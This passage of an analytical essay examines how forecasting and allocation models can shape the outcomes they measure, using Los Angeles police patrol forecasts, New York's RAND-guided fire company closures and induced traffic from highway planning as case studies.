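The department's planners blamed the early errors on too little data. LEMRAS needed about a year's worth, and four of the five divisions had less than six months' worth. That can't be the whole explanation, because Van Nuys had been collecting data since 1969, and its forecast of officer-initiated events in period 4 was the worst of the five, 66 percent too low.

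Badly set smoothing parameters are another possible cause. If *a* is too small, the forecast lags behind any change, and if it is too large, the forecast responds to noise. Chaiken and Dormont thought this was the likely reason for the errors in the city's forecasts of calls, and added that the city lacked the statistical expertise to fix it. Either a shared setting or a change in what officers had to log would explain why all five divisions fell short by similar amounts, between 55 and 66 percent.

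In a feedback loop, by contrast, more cars on free patrol would find more incidents, and forecasts based on the old records would be too low until the new records reached the files. One detail in the tables favours this account. According to a later evaluation by the department, only North Hollywood had enough cars to follow the forecasts' deployment recommendations and still spare some for preventive patrol. Officer-initiated events rose by 50 percent there between periods 4 and 5, compared with 22 to 30 percent in the other four divisions.

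That is suggestive, but it is one division over eight weeks, and the rise elsewhere must have had another cause. The recovery by period 6 does not help to choose between the explanations, because a program that gave each new week about a quarter of the weight would have closed a 56 percent gap at roughly this speed whatever had opened it. If the extra events did come from extra patrols, the improved accuracy only means that the program had included the effects of the deployment in its forecasts and would now count them as a need for cars. To settle the matter, a researcher would need the number of cars each division fielded in those weeks. If officer-initiated events jumped where the number of cars had not changed, feedback was not the cause.

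The totals also hid large errors on individual shifts. The department wanted each forecast to fall within 10 percent of the actual number of calls. In period 6, the forecasts met this standard for 64 of the 105 combinations of division, weekday and shift. Each combination averaged only about 214 calls over the four weeks, so with Poisson variation even a perfect forecast would miss by more than 10 percent about one time in seven. An agency that does not allow for chance may look for a feedback loop or a faulty parameter to explain errors that no method could remove.

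### How far the output changed deployment

A feedback loop also needs people to act on the system's output, and in Los Angeles few did. The department dropped the forecasts in March 1974, partly because of their errors and partly because it had begun to assign most patrol cars to fixed neighbourhoods. It kept the system's reports on past workload and tried them across the city in the second half of 1975. Commanders moved 156 officers based on those reports, about 4 percent of a uniformed force of nearly 4,000. By the summer of 1976, according to Colton, six of the 17 divisions relied on the reports for all the officers they were free to move, six used them less and five did not appear to use them.

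Residents could also pressure commanders into overriding the computer. In St. Louis, the new method would have taken officers away from the Second District, a wealthy area with little crime. Citizens' groups threatened to march on the district headquarters, and commanders gave the district more cars than the program recommended.

The feedback loop is weaker when a formula controls fewer assignments, and the Los Angeles figures allow a rough estimate of how much weaker. In 1976 the department had 3,860 uniformed officers, of whom 3,160 held fixed posts. It could use the formula to assign only the other 700, or 18 percent. If a recording error raised one division's measured workload by 10 percent, the division's share of these 700 officers would also rise by 10 percent, adding about 1.8 percent to its total strength. If recorded work then rose in proportion to officers, the original error would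 inflate the division's measured workload by 1.8 percent in the next round and 0.3 percent in the one after. If the formula had assigned every officer, the inflation would have stayed at 10 percent each round.

With so few officers moved, it was also hard to show that the system did any good. Dispatch delays fell in 1975, but they began falling before the citywide trial of the reports.

### Why good forecasts of calls do not measure crime

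Patrols had little influence on residents' calls, but a forecast that matches the calls has only been shown to predict calls. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims telephone the police about 600 of them in one district and 300 in the other. A forecast that predicts calls perfectly will give 600 and 300. If the police assign cars in proportion to the forecast, the second district will get half as many cars as the first for the same number of burglaries. If its residents then stop calling because nobody comes, the forecast will fall too and still match the calls.

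The computer maps that guided the Ninth District's preventive cars had a similar weakness. Crowther tested them by comparing the crimes recorded in each small area over 21 days with those recorded over the next nine days, and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.78. But the department was using the maps to direct patrols during the test, so the patrols could have raised or lowered the counts in the marked areas. Finding out how much crime occurred in a district required an independent measure.

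### Asking the victims

In 1966, President Johnson's crime commission paid for the first large surveys that asked people directly whether they had been victims of crime. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed one adult in each of 10,000 households across the country about crimes against anyone in the household during the previous year. The commission published the results in *The Challenge of Crime in a Free Society* (1967), next to the police figures for crimes against individuals.

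| Crimes per 100,000 people | Survey | Police figures | Victims who had not told the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 94 | 61 | 35% |
| Aggravated assault | 218 | 107 | 35% |
| Burglary | 949 | 300 | 42% |
| Theft of $50 or more | 607 | 267 | 40% |
| Vehicle theft | 206 | 226 | 11% |

The burglary row suggests that unreported crime explains only part of the gap. If 58 percent of victims told the police, the police should have known of about 550 burglaries per 100,000 people, but they counted 300. Either officers failed to record many of the burglaries residents reported, or victims told interviewers about events that had happened too long ago or were not burglaries. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the survey's reviewers threw out roughly a third of the incidents people described.

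Separate teams surveyed selected police precincts in Washington, Chicago and Boston. In three Washington precincts, the survey found three to ten times as many offences as the police had recorded, depending on the precinct and the type of crime. The undercount was evidently uneven, and uneven undercounting misdirects patrol cars. If every precinct had missed the same fraction of its crimes, the shares in a patrol formula would have been correct.

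In July 1972 the Census Bureau began the National Crime Survey, a permanent victim survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers returned to each household every six months for three years. They used the first visit only to set a starting date, because people tend to recall old crimes as recent ones. The bureau also ran separate surveys of about 10,000 households each in 26 cities. The first group of cities, surveyed in 1972, included St. Louis, and the bureau surveyed Los Angeles in 1973. The police did not collect these data or choose whom to interview, so how they used their patrol cars could not change who answered.

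Victim surveys had errors too. In San Jose, California, in 1971, interviewers visited people whom police files listed as victims, without telling them they had been chosen from those files. About 90 percent of the burglary victims mentioned the burglary, but only about half of the assault victims mentioned the assault, and people attacked by relatives were the least likely to mention it. Surveys also leave out offences with no victim to interview, such as drug sales, and police records of these offences are among those that depend most on where officers look.

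The main limitation of the victim surveys for patrol planning was sample size. A sample of 10,000 households spread evenly over the nine St. Louis police districts would include about 1,100 in each. If burglars break into one home in 20 each year, a district's sample should contain about 55 burgled households, but the count could range from about 40 to 70 by chance alone. Two districts whose true burglary rates differed by a quarter could easily show the same rate in the survey. In one of the small areas that St. Louis used for its maps, the sample would contain about 20 households and perhaps one burglary. The surveys also sampled people where they lived, while patrols have to cover the places where crimes happen, so a suburban shopper robbed downtown would not appear in the city's survey.

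A department could still have used a city survey to learn which of its own records to trust. In the 1966 figures, victims reported nearly nine in ten vehicle thefts but only about six in ten burglaries. Counts of stolen cars therefore allow a fairer comparison between neighbourhoods than counts of burglaries, and researchers can check them against insurers' separate files. If a formula keeps sending more patrol cars to a district where recorded burglaries are rising but recorded vehicle thefts are not, the burglary records there are worth checking.

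## When the decision changes the outcome: New York fire companies

When a city closes a fire company, more buildings may burn, so the decision may change the outcome. Between 1972 and 1975, New York City closed or moved dozens of fire companies with the help of mathematical models, while fires were destroying parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn. Critics argue that the closures caused much of the destruction.

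The models came from the New York City-RAND Institute, a partnership between the city and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had worked mainly for the military. The institute's fire project ran from 1968 to 1975. Fire alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while firefighting resources stayed almost constant, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Kolesar was on the project team.

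### How the models measured protection

The institute's simplest model estimates how far the nearest free company has to travel. If a district has four times as many companies, each covers a quarter of the area, and a quarter of the area is half as wide. The average distance therefore falls by half. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives the working formula as

*D* = *k* × √(*A* / (*M* − *b*))

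where *D* is the average distance in miles, *A* is the district's area in square miles, *M* is the number of companies stationed there and *b* is the average number already busy. The constant *k* was about 0.55 for fire companies in every city the institute studied. For trips longer than 0.38 miles, the average travel time in minutes was about 0.65 + 1.70*D*.

Suppose a crowded district of four square miles has ten engines, and five are busy on a summer evening. The nearest free engine is on average 0.49 miles away and takes 89 seconds to arrive. If the city closes one engine, the distance rises to 0.55 miles and the travel time to 95 seconds. An outlying district of 12 square miles has four engines, all normally free. Closing one there raises the travel time from 136 seconds to 151. A closure therefore adds six seconds in the crowded district and 15 in the outlying one, and the crowded district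 still gets the faster response.

A planner who wants equal travel times will therefore close the engine in the crowded district. But if that district has ten times as many fires as the outlying one, closing an engine there adds about four times as much total delay. A planner who wants the lowest average travel time to all fires would close the outlying engine instead. The institute's Parametric Allocation Model, which it developed in 1972 and 1973, let officials choose a compromise between these two aims by setting a single number.

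New York balanced response times among areas of similar hazard. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Department Performance Management*, quotes the RAND team's explanation that a company could close in an area with "favorable response times" if response times there would still be as good as in other areas of the same hazard. The hazard classes were broad. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, list seven. They complain that one class grouped East Flatbush in Brooklyn with Riverdale in the Bronx, despite their different housing and population density.

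Planners could use a siting model to choose among individual firehouses. It calculated the travel time from each firehouse to each street alarm box, then compared the present arrangement with a proposed one. It gave average and maximum times and estimated each company's workload from past alarms. The model assumed that every company was in its firehouse when an alarm came in, which Walker considered acceptable if the average company was free at least 90 percent of the time. Some New York companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. Even at ten minutes each, those calls would have kept a company busy 15 percent of the time.

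### Which closures followed a model

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. It also introduced "adaptive response" in areas with many fires, sending fewer companies at first to alarms likely to be less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) put the savings at more than $5 million a year.

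Accounts differ on how much the square-root formula determined these changes. Walker calls it the principal model behind them, and Wallace and Wallace call it the sole basis. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says only that the changes were "based partially" on the analysis. The formula applies to whole districts and does not account for where each firehouse stands, so officials must have had other grounds for choosing particular companies.

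The later closures came during the city's fiscal crisis. The most detailed list of them is in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, Wolfe's rebuttal of Flood's book, which blamed the fires partly on the fire chief, John O'Hagan. Wolfe is a member of O'Hagan's family and writes to defend him, but cites annual reports, court files and the census.

| Date | What the city did | How models came in | How money came in |
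|---|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Disbanded six companies and moved seven | Square-root formula | Budget pressure was growing |
| December 1974 | Closed eight companies | Allocation model helped pick the districts | The mayor wanted 12 closures and O'Hagan bargained for eight |
| July 1975 | Closed 21 companies, then reopened them all within weeks | Allocation model helped pick the districts | The city laid off 1,600 firefighters, then received state money |
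| November 1975 | Closed seven companies | Allocation and siting models, according to the Wallaces | Fiscal crisis |

In 1974 and 1975, the budget largely determined how many fire companies closed, and the models helped determine where. Green and Kolesar add that "overtly political" considerations also influenced the decisions.

According to Wolfe, the city cut 19 percent of the fire department's workforce but only 7 percent of its companies. Thomson reports that in 1975 the department reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. Neither the square-root formula nor the siting model has a term for crew size, so a smaller crew that arrived in the same time counted as equal protection.

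Even the number of closures is disputed. The Wallaces counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, according to Thomson. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations and ten permanently disbanded companies by 1978. Wolfe counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, leaving out special units. Some companies closed for only a few days, and others moved a few streets or changed their number at the same address, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a closure before measuring its effects.

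### How a closure could make itself look justified

In the alleged loop, closing a fire company slows the response to fires, so fires do more damage. Landlords then abandon damaged buildings, residents leave, and fewer alarms come from the district. When planners next run the model, the district appears to need fewer companies.

The square-root formula shows how the last step could work. The number of busy companies, *b*, is the number of alarms per hour multiplied by the hours of work each alarm takes. Planners took both figures from past records and held them fixed when they compared arrangements. The table continues the crowded-district example with invented changes in *b*.

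| Stage | Engines | Busy | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 10 | 5 | 89 seconds |
| After it, as the planner predicts | 9 | 5 | 95 seconds |
| Fires grow and take 10 percent more work | 9 | 5.5 | 99 seconds |
| Half the alarms disappear along with buildings and residents | 9 | 2.75 | 84 seconds |

The loop is damping at first and amplifying later. While fires are increasing, more engines are busy and the estimated travel time rises, which should protect the district from further cuts if planners use up-to-date records. Once much of the district has emptied, its travel time is shorter than before the closure, so the balancing rule would mark it for another cut. At that stage, the first closure would appear harmless in the model's figures.

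### Closure and slower response

Closures almost certainly lengthen some journeys, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute based its travel times on about 2,000 responses timed by 15 fire department vehicles in the summer of 1971. According to the Wallaces, 11 of the 15 were in Lower Manhattan, none was in the Bronx, and none was an engine. Wolfe replies that engines lacked odometers that measured tenths of a mile, and that the busiest companies had no time to keep the records. These explanations are reasonable, but the sample still left out the conditions that mattered most.

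Travel time was also measured only as far as the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace estimate that getting water on the fire took another two to ten minutes, with the longest delays in crowded tenements. Dispatching could take five minutes or more at peak times, according to a RAND report that Wolfe quotes. An average of six extra seconds of travel is small compared with either delay. That weakens the case against the closures, unless the average hides much longer trips on evenings when several fires broke out together and the next engine had to come from much farther away.

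Other changes in the same months also weakened the response. The complaint in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), a federal lawsuit over the cuts, alleged that in August 1972 the city reduced the usual first response to a street alarm box from three engines to two. Adaptive response reduced it further in the areas with the most fires. The department was also installing voice alarm boxes and sent only one engine if nobody spoke. If fires did more damage after November 1972, the closures may have caused only a small part of the increase.

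### Slower response and more damage

In the 1975 article that Thomson quotes, the RAND team presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown." In an internal memo from 1972 or 1973, Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth. As the Wallaces describe it, he proposed relating property damage to the distance travelled to fires in 1968 and 1969, then testing the result on fires from the next two years.

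Ignall also listed the obstacles. The records lacked response times and a good measure of how large a fire was when the first company arrived. Some fires burned for a long time before anyone noticed them, and some grew much faster than others, which could easily hide the effect of a short delay. The city also put firehouses close together where buildings burned most readily, so a simple comparison might show the worst damage where engines had the shortest distance to travel.

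### Damage, abandonment and departure

The closures began in 1972, too late to have started the wave of fires. Wallace and Wallace themselves date the sudden spread of fires to 1968, the year the unions won 16 additional companies for poor neighbourhoods. By 1969, landlords were already abandoning buildings in the most crowded areas. In its master plan that year, the city expected residents to vacate between two-thirds and three-quarters of the homes in one South Bronx district within five years. The closures could still have sped up this decline.

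Disinvestment is a strong rival explanation. *The Fires Next Time*, a New Politics review of the book that Wolfe attacks, describes how banks and a federal agency denied loans to non-white neighbourhoods, leaving owners without money for maintenance. Poor maintenance can lead to both fires and abandonment, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Abandonment can also spread by itself. The Wallaces quote Michael Dear's study of Philadelphia, in which scattered empty houses grew into clusters as owners followed their neighbours' example.

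Fire department figures cited by Wolfe show how closely fire and abandonment were connected. Structural fires in the Bronx rose from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,738 in 1975. Fires in vacant buildings rose from 1,885 to 4,130, which would account for 80 percent of the total increase. But the 1975 category also included deteriorating buildings that were only partly vacant, so the true share was probably lower. Both explanations predict this pattern, because empty buildings burn more often whether their owners left because of earlier fires or because they could not get a loan.

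It is hard to tell how common arson was because fire marshals did not investigate every suspicious fire. From 1972 to 1977, investigators found arson in 3,600 to 4,600 fires a year, no more than about 9 percent of the structural fires in 1977. A fire chief estimated that year that full investigation would put the share at 25 to 40 percent. That estimate was a guess, but the incomplete investigations mean that the lower figure does not show that arson was rare. Even a deliberately set fire does more damage if firefighters arrive late, so the closures could have affected how far fires spread even where arson started them.

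The Bronx lost homes and people, but the losses were uneven. Between 1970 and 1981 it lost more than 100,000 housing units, a fifth of its stock, according to Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire*. Its population fell by nearly 303,000 in the 1970s. Yet Wolfe reports that 206 of its 340 census tracts kept or increased their number of homes, while 38 lost at least half.

One widely repeated figure appears to be wrong. New Politics says that a South Bronx neighbourhood with 836 buildings in 1970 had nine left in 1980. Wolfe traces the claim to census tract 2, where the census counted 836 housing units in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. The tract's population also grew, from 2,737 to 3,376. Anyone who used the nine-building figure to validate the loop would be relying on destruction that did not happen there.

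### Fewer alarms and less apparent need

For the years of the main closures, this part of the loop has the weakest support. Alarms dipped slightly around 1972 but later exceeded 450,000 a year citywide, about twice the 1968 figure. So the cuts of 1974 and 1975 cannot have been a response to a citywide fall in demand, although alarms may have fallen in some burned-out districts. Structural fires in the Bronx fell by 28 percent between 1976 and 1978, but the city had already made most of its cuts by then.

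Past decisions also led to closures more directly. Thomson points out that when the department was growing, New York put companies where there were many fires, which gave those areas short response times. When money ran out, the short response times marked the same areas for cuts. In data on more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010, Thomson found that areas with short response times also had heavy losses. Of 26 closures that the city carried out in 2003 or proposed in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. A rule that compares response times can therefore treat companies that were added to meet a need as surplus, even if the number of fires never changes.

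Some officials also wanted to withdraw services deliberately. In 1976 Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, proposed speeding up population loss in declining neighbourhoods so the city could concentrate further service cuts there. This policy, known as planned shrinkage, could have the same result as the feedback loop without any model. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher would need to know whether planners entered the lower alarm counts into a later allocation or officials had already decided which neighbourhoods to give up.

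### Response time as a stand-in for harm

The RAND team knew that response time was a proxy. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using "internal" measures of a fire department's performance, such as response times and the share of companies that are free, in place of "global" ones, such as deaths, injuries and property damage. Proxies have a practical advantage because a planner can calculate travel times, but not deaths, for an arrangement that does not yet exist.

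Wallace and Wallace regard this choice as the central mistake. They argue that the global measures supported keeping companies in the areas where the internal measures supported cutting them. The crowded district in the example shows how this can happen: its extra travel time is only six seconds, but the delay applies to many fires, and fire spreads quickly through a tenement. In a passage that Thomson quotes, the Wallaces also objected that RAND had validated its simpler models only against its own simulation. That criticism goes too far for travel times, which the institute also measured on the street, but it holds for fire damage, and a model that predicts travel times correctly can still misjudge how much harm a closure will do.

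In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) answered that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years. They also complained that the paper the Wallaces claimed to be criticising barely mentioned New York. Wolfe, apparently drawing on the same reply, gives figures on the harm itself. The city had 5.4 deaths per 1,000 structural fires from 1972 to 1978, compared with 6.1 from 1958 to 1971. In 1976, 289 people died in fires, fewer than the 340 the Wallaces had projected.

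These figures are evidence against a general collapse in the department's ability to save lives. They are weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because closures could increase the number of fires as well as deaths. If fires rose by 20 percent and deaths per fire fell by 11 percent, total deaths would still rise by about 7 percent. Using a different denominator can even reverse the trend. By Wolfe's rough calculation, fire deaths per million residents rose by 61 percent during O'Hagan's 14 years in charge. Citywide ratios also cannot show whether deaths moved from districts that kept their companies to districts that lost them.

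The team's later accounts are mainly about how the city came to use the models. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, Kolesar (2012) tries to explain the fire project's "high impact", but a model can have a great impact on a fire department whether its effect on fires is good or bad. Green and Kolesar say that the models' strong analytic basis helped the city defeat lawsuits by the firefighters' union and affected neighbourhoods. But according to Wolfe, the judges in the two main federal cases only refused to suspend the closures while the suits continued, and the plaintiffs later withdrew. Neither court ruled finally on whether the city had targeted neighbourhoods by race, and such a ruling would not have settled whether the closures caused more damage.

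### The comparison that would settle it

A researcher would need to compare districts that lost a company with districts that nearly did. The two groups should have had similar buildings, vacancy rates and trends in fires before November 1972. A researcher could use the balancing rule to find them, because some areas had response times just short enough to lose a company, while others of the same hazard class narrowly kept theirs. If damage per fire then rose more in the areas that lost companies, arson and disinvestment would be poor explanations, unless they also increased in those areas at the same time.

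Deaths would be too rare for this test. The city had more than 200 engine districts and roughly 250 to 300 fire deaths a year, or between one and two per district. Even if the six companies disbanded in 1972 had served districts with three times the average number of deaths, those districts would have had about 25 deaths a year in total. A rise of a fifth would be no larger than ordinary chance variation. Each district had more than 200 structural fires a year, and the department's annual reports classified them by severity and by how much of the building was involved. The share of fires that spread beyond one room or one building would be a better outcome to compare. Insurance claims could provide an independent measure, although many tenants had no insurance.

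The number of times each company went out would be a poor measure. In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same firehouse as the overworked Engine 82. The next year they were the two busiest engines in the city. Dispatchers were supposed to send three engines to every alarm but often had fewer available, and RAND found that they were using the new engine to make up the number. The extra company increased the number of responses without any increase in fires. After a closure, the same rule could make a district's workload appear to fall. The comparison districts should also be far enough away that their engines were not covering for the closed company.

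Wallace and Wallace's account of the fires does not include such a comparison. According to Thomson, their statistical articles relate the locations of the cuts to later increases in fires, which does not by itself separate the effect of the closures from that of the decline already under way. The borough totals that Wolfe reports allow only a crude test. Between 1969 and 1976, structural fires rose by 28 percent in the Bronx and by 17 percent in the rest of the city. The critics would expect a larger rise in the Bronx, but the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, and some of the disputed closures were in Brooklyn and Manhattan.

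## When a forecast helps bring about what it predicts: highway planning

The evidence that building urban highways causes more driving is much stronger than the disputed evidence that closing fire companies caused more fires. Planners forecast how much traffic a road will carry, build it partly because of that forecast, and later count the vehicles. The count can match the forecast closely even if many of the trips would not have happened without the road.

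### The four-step model

The Chicago Area Transportation Study, founded in 1955, did much to develop the standard forecasting method. According to the Chicago Metropolitan Agency for Planning's *Prior Plans*, the study's first plan, adopted in 1962, looked ahead to 1980, and later federal planning requirements were based on the Chicago approach. *Comprehensive Transportation Planning* (1958) describes that approach as forecasting traffic from future land uses. In its usual form, the calculation has four steps:

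1. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone of the city, based on its land use, residents and jobs.
2. Trip distribution matches starting zones with destinations.
3. Mode choice divides the trips between cars and public transport. Some early studies did this before distribution.
4. Assignment places the car trips on particular roads, usually along the quickest route, to give a daily volume for each road.

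Chicago's distribution rule ranked possible destinations by travel time from the starting zone. It assumed that a traveller considers them in that order and accepts each one with a small probability, *L*. If a zone contains *v* destinations and *V* others are closer, its share of the trips is about

*e*^(−*LV*) − *e*^(−*L*(*V* + *v*))

Suppose *L* is 0.001, the zone has 500 destinations and 1,000 others are closer. The zone then receives 14 percent of the trips. If a new expressway makes it the quickest zone to reach, *V* falls to zero and the zone's share rises to 39 percent. Planners who recalculated the ranking for each proposed network could therefore allow for people choosing more distant destinations, but the total number of trips in the forecast stayed the same.

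Planners then used the forecast volumes to choose a plan. In *Evaluating Urban Transportation Systems*, Haikalis and Campbell (1963) compared each plan's cost with its benefits to travellers, such as faster journeys and fewer accidents, on an average weekday in a future year.

### What the model held fixed

The Chicago planners forecast land use first and derived traffic from it. John Hamburg of the Chicago study defended this order in *Land Use Projections For Predicting Future Traffic*, arguing that traffic is movement between land uses, which change slowly. The study expected the area's population to grow from 5.2 million in 1956 to 7.75 million in 1980. It distributed the additional people among 582 zones according to how much room each had and how accessible it was. Zones already more than 75 percent developed kept their 1956 density.

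The planners forecast trips to shops and public buildings by applying the trip rates from their 1956 surveys to the land use expected for 1980. Those rates reflected how often people travelled on the roads of 1956, so the forecast could not account for the same household making more trips on a faster network.

Hamburg recognised part of the problem. The planners used a forecast of where people would settle to decide where to put the new roads, and the roads would in turn help determine where people settled. Hamburg called this a "circular effect" and thought it would be small if the roads did not make some directions from the centre much more accessible than others. But that condition only limits how far growth shifts from one side of the city to another. If new expressways improved access equally in every direction, people could still move farther out and drive more.

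When the planners estimated a zone's future population, they also considered how close the zone was to an expressway. If they included planned expressways, they were predicting that people would live near those roads and then counting those people's trips as a reason to build them.

### An accurate forecast and a justified decision

Suppose planners forecast that 100,000 vehicles a day will travel along a corridor, and the city builds an expressway to carry them. Counters later record 98,000 vehicles a day across all the corridor's roads, so the forecast was 2 percent too high. But without the expressway, only 80,000 would have travelled there. The table adds invented journey times.

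| | Without the expressway | With the expressway |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' forecast | 100,000 vehicles, 40 minutes each | 100,000 vehicles, 20 minutes each |
| What would happen | 80,000 vehicles, 30 minutes each | 98,000 vehicles, 20 minutes each |

The planners expect to save 100,000 drivers 20 minutes each, or about 33,300 hours a day. But 80,000 drivers save only ten minutes each, or about 13,300 hours. The other 18,000 gain less, because they would not have made the trip at the old journey time. Some would have driven if it had taken 29 minutes, while others find it barely worth driving at 20. Economists usually credit such drivers with half the time saving on average, which adds 1,500 hours. The total is about 14,800 hours, less than half of what the planners expected.

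If building and running the expressway costs the equivalent of 20,000 hours a day, the city would have been better off without it. Yet the traffic count and journey time match the forecast. The planners misjudged what would have happened without the expressway, which a traffic count can't measure. This is outcome change, and it becomes a feedback loop if planners use the 98,000 to judge their model or to set the starting point for the next forecast.

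The 18,000 extra trips have some value. In *The Traffic Inducement Effect*, Hansen explains that on a congested road new drivers slow everyone else, so the benefit is smaller than it would be if traffic stayed fixed. On a road that stays uncongested, new drivers add to the benefit. New traffic alone therefore doesn't show that a road was a bad investment.

### How researchers detected induced traffic

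In an early and influential 1962 paper, "The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion", the American economist Anthony Downs argued that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to fill the available capacity. When an expressway gets faster, drivers switch to it from other roads and other times of day, and some public transport passengers start to drive. This continues until the expressway is about as slow as the alternatives.

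Downs reasoned from how commuters behave and did not measure how much driving a new road caused. His law could hold even if total driving did not change, because drivers who switch roads or travel times can fill an expressway by themselves. *Induced travel* is a different quantity, which the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020) defines as the increase in vehicle miles that results from added highway capacity.

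British evidence came from comparing traffic forecasts with later counts. According to Travelwest's *Induced motor traffic* (2020), the editors of a journal had complained that most British politicians believed induced traffic was absent or negligible. The government asked its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment to investigate, and the transport secretary published the committee's report on 19 December 1994 (Hansard, 1994). The official forecasts had left out induced traffic. Traffic averaged about 10 percent above forecast on 151 improved roads, and about 16 percent above forecast on 85 older roads that the improvements were meant to relieve. If more drivers than expected had simply switched to the improved roads, the older ones would have had less traffic than forecast. Unexpectedly fast economic growth could still explain part of the excess on both.

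The committee concluded that induced traffic was real but varied widely from place to place. In a passage quoted by the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, it called the matter "of profound importance to the value-for-money assessment of the road programme". The institute also cites a later study by Metz of the M25, London's orbital motorway, which found that traffic rose by up to 23 percent within two to three years of a widening, but speeds did not improve as projected. The scheme would have looked like a success if judged by how many vehicles used the new lanes.

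Hansen says the ideal test would add roads to one of two identical regions and compare their traffic over time. Since nobody can do this, Hansen used changes in California's roads and expressed the results as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that 10 percent more road capacity leads to about 5 percent more traffic.

On 18 stretches of California highway that the state widened in the 1960s and 1970s, the elasticity was 0.2 to 0.3 after four years and 0.35 to 0.43 after 16. For whole areas, Hansen compared state highway traffic with lane-miles from 1973 to 1990, allowing for population, income and statewide trends, and found an elasticity of 0.62 for counties and 0.94 for metropolitan areas. One likely reason for the higher figures is that a driver who takes a longer trip because of one widened road also adds traffic to others. Some of the traffic may also have moved from local streets,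 which the figures did not cover. Hansen looked for this shift and found no clear sign of it, but the data were poor.

A more serious weakness of these estimates is that governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so roads and traffic could rise together even if new roads caused no extra driving. In Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments*, Robert Cervero describes work with Hansen that estimated both the effect of roads on traffic and the effect of traffic on roads. They still found induced travel, but also found that 10 percent more traffic was associated with 3 percent more road capacity. Cervero remained dissatisfied with the use of county data, since drivers respond to conditions in particular corridors.

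Together, the two effects give a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength. If traffic grows by 10 percent for an outside reason, governments add 3 percent more capacity. At Hansen's county elasticity of 0.62, that capacity induces another 1.9 percent of traffic, which leads to 0.6 percent more capacity, and so on. Traffic ends up about 12.3 percent higher instead of 10 percent. On these figures, the loop adds about a quarter to the original growth and then fades, although both effects were stronger over longer periods.

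Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, separated the effect of roads on traffic from the effect of traffic on roads. They compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, using differences in roads that followed from a 1947 interstate plan, 1898 railway routes and the routes of early explorers. These routes help explain why some cities have more interstate lanes than others, but nobody chose them in response to traffic in the 1980s. The resulting elasticity was 1.03, so 10 percent more interstate lanes led to about 10 percent more driving on them. The additional driving came from residents, commercial vehicles and people moving to the area, and little came from other roads.

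The method works only if the old routes affect present-day driving solely through the roads. The routes could also have influenced which cities grew and what industries those cities attracted, so Duranton and Turner adjusted for geography and past population. These adjustments can't rule out every other path, but the estimate is close to Hansen's metropolitan figure, which came from a different method and different data.

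### Forecasts that missed

Many highway forecasts were inaccurate, so they did not reliably fulfill themselves. Planners expected the Chicago study area to grow by 2.5 million people. Even with new roads, it gained well under a million, judging by the 1980 census, which counted about 5.9 million people in Cook and DuPage counties, which made up most of the area. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecasts with actual traffic for 183 road projects and found that half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent.

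Some of the causes had little to do with any particular road. *Transportation Models In the Policy-Making Process* (Brinkman and Goldman, 1998) reports a talk in which Genevieve Giuliano listed three changes that far exceeded predictions: the spread of homes and jobs into the suburbs, the number of women in paid work, and the decline in household size. All three increased car use. A forecast that assumed too many residents and too little driving per resident could still give the right total, so an accurate total can hide errors in the model.

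Outcome change can occur even when a forecast is inaccurate. In the corridor example, traffic without the expressway would have been 20,000 vehicles a day below the forecast. The expressway added 18,000, closing 90 percent of that gap. If the count had been 86,000, the expressway would have closed only 30 percent of the gap and the forecast would look poor, but the expressway would still have caused 6,000 trips a day. In the British comparison, the forecasts were too low partly because they left out induced traffic, so outcome change made them less accurate.

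A test of a model should therefore check the model's response to new roads as well as its accuracy. *Verifying the Accuracy of Land Use Models* (Rodier, 2005) evaluated both for the Sacramento region over a ten-year period.

### The Bay Area lawsuits and current rules

In 1989 two environmental groups, Citizens for a Better Environment and the Sierra Club, sued the San Francisco Bay Area's planning agencies for failing to carry out a 1982 air quality plan. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Deukmejian* (1990) that the region had fallen behind on ozone and carbon monoxide and that the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, the regional transport planner, had not put its contingency plan into effect.

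The dispute over travel models came from the commission's duty to check that highway projects were consistent with the air quality plan. The plaintiffs argued that the commission planned freeways to serve forecast development without considering how those freeways would change development. The commission was a national leader in modelling, and in its model access to destinations did affect car ownership, which in turn affected the number of trips. The experts disagreed about how much additional travel new highway capacity would cause. Peter Stopher, for the Sierra Club, argued that congestion was making people avoid or combine trips. Greig Harvey, for the commission, argued that drivers on new highways would come from other routes, times and destinations.

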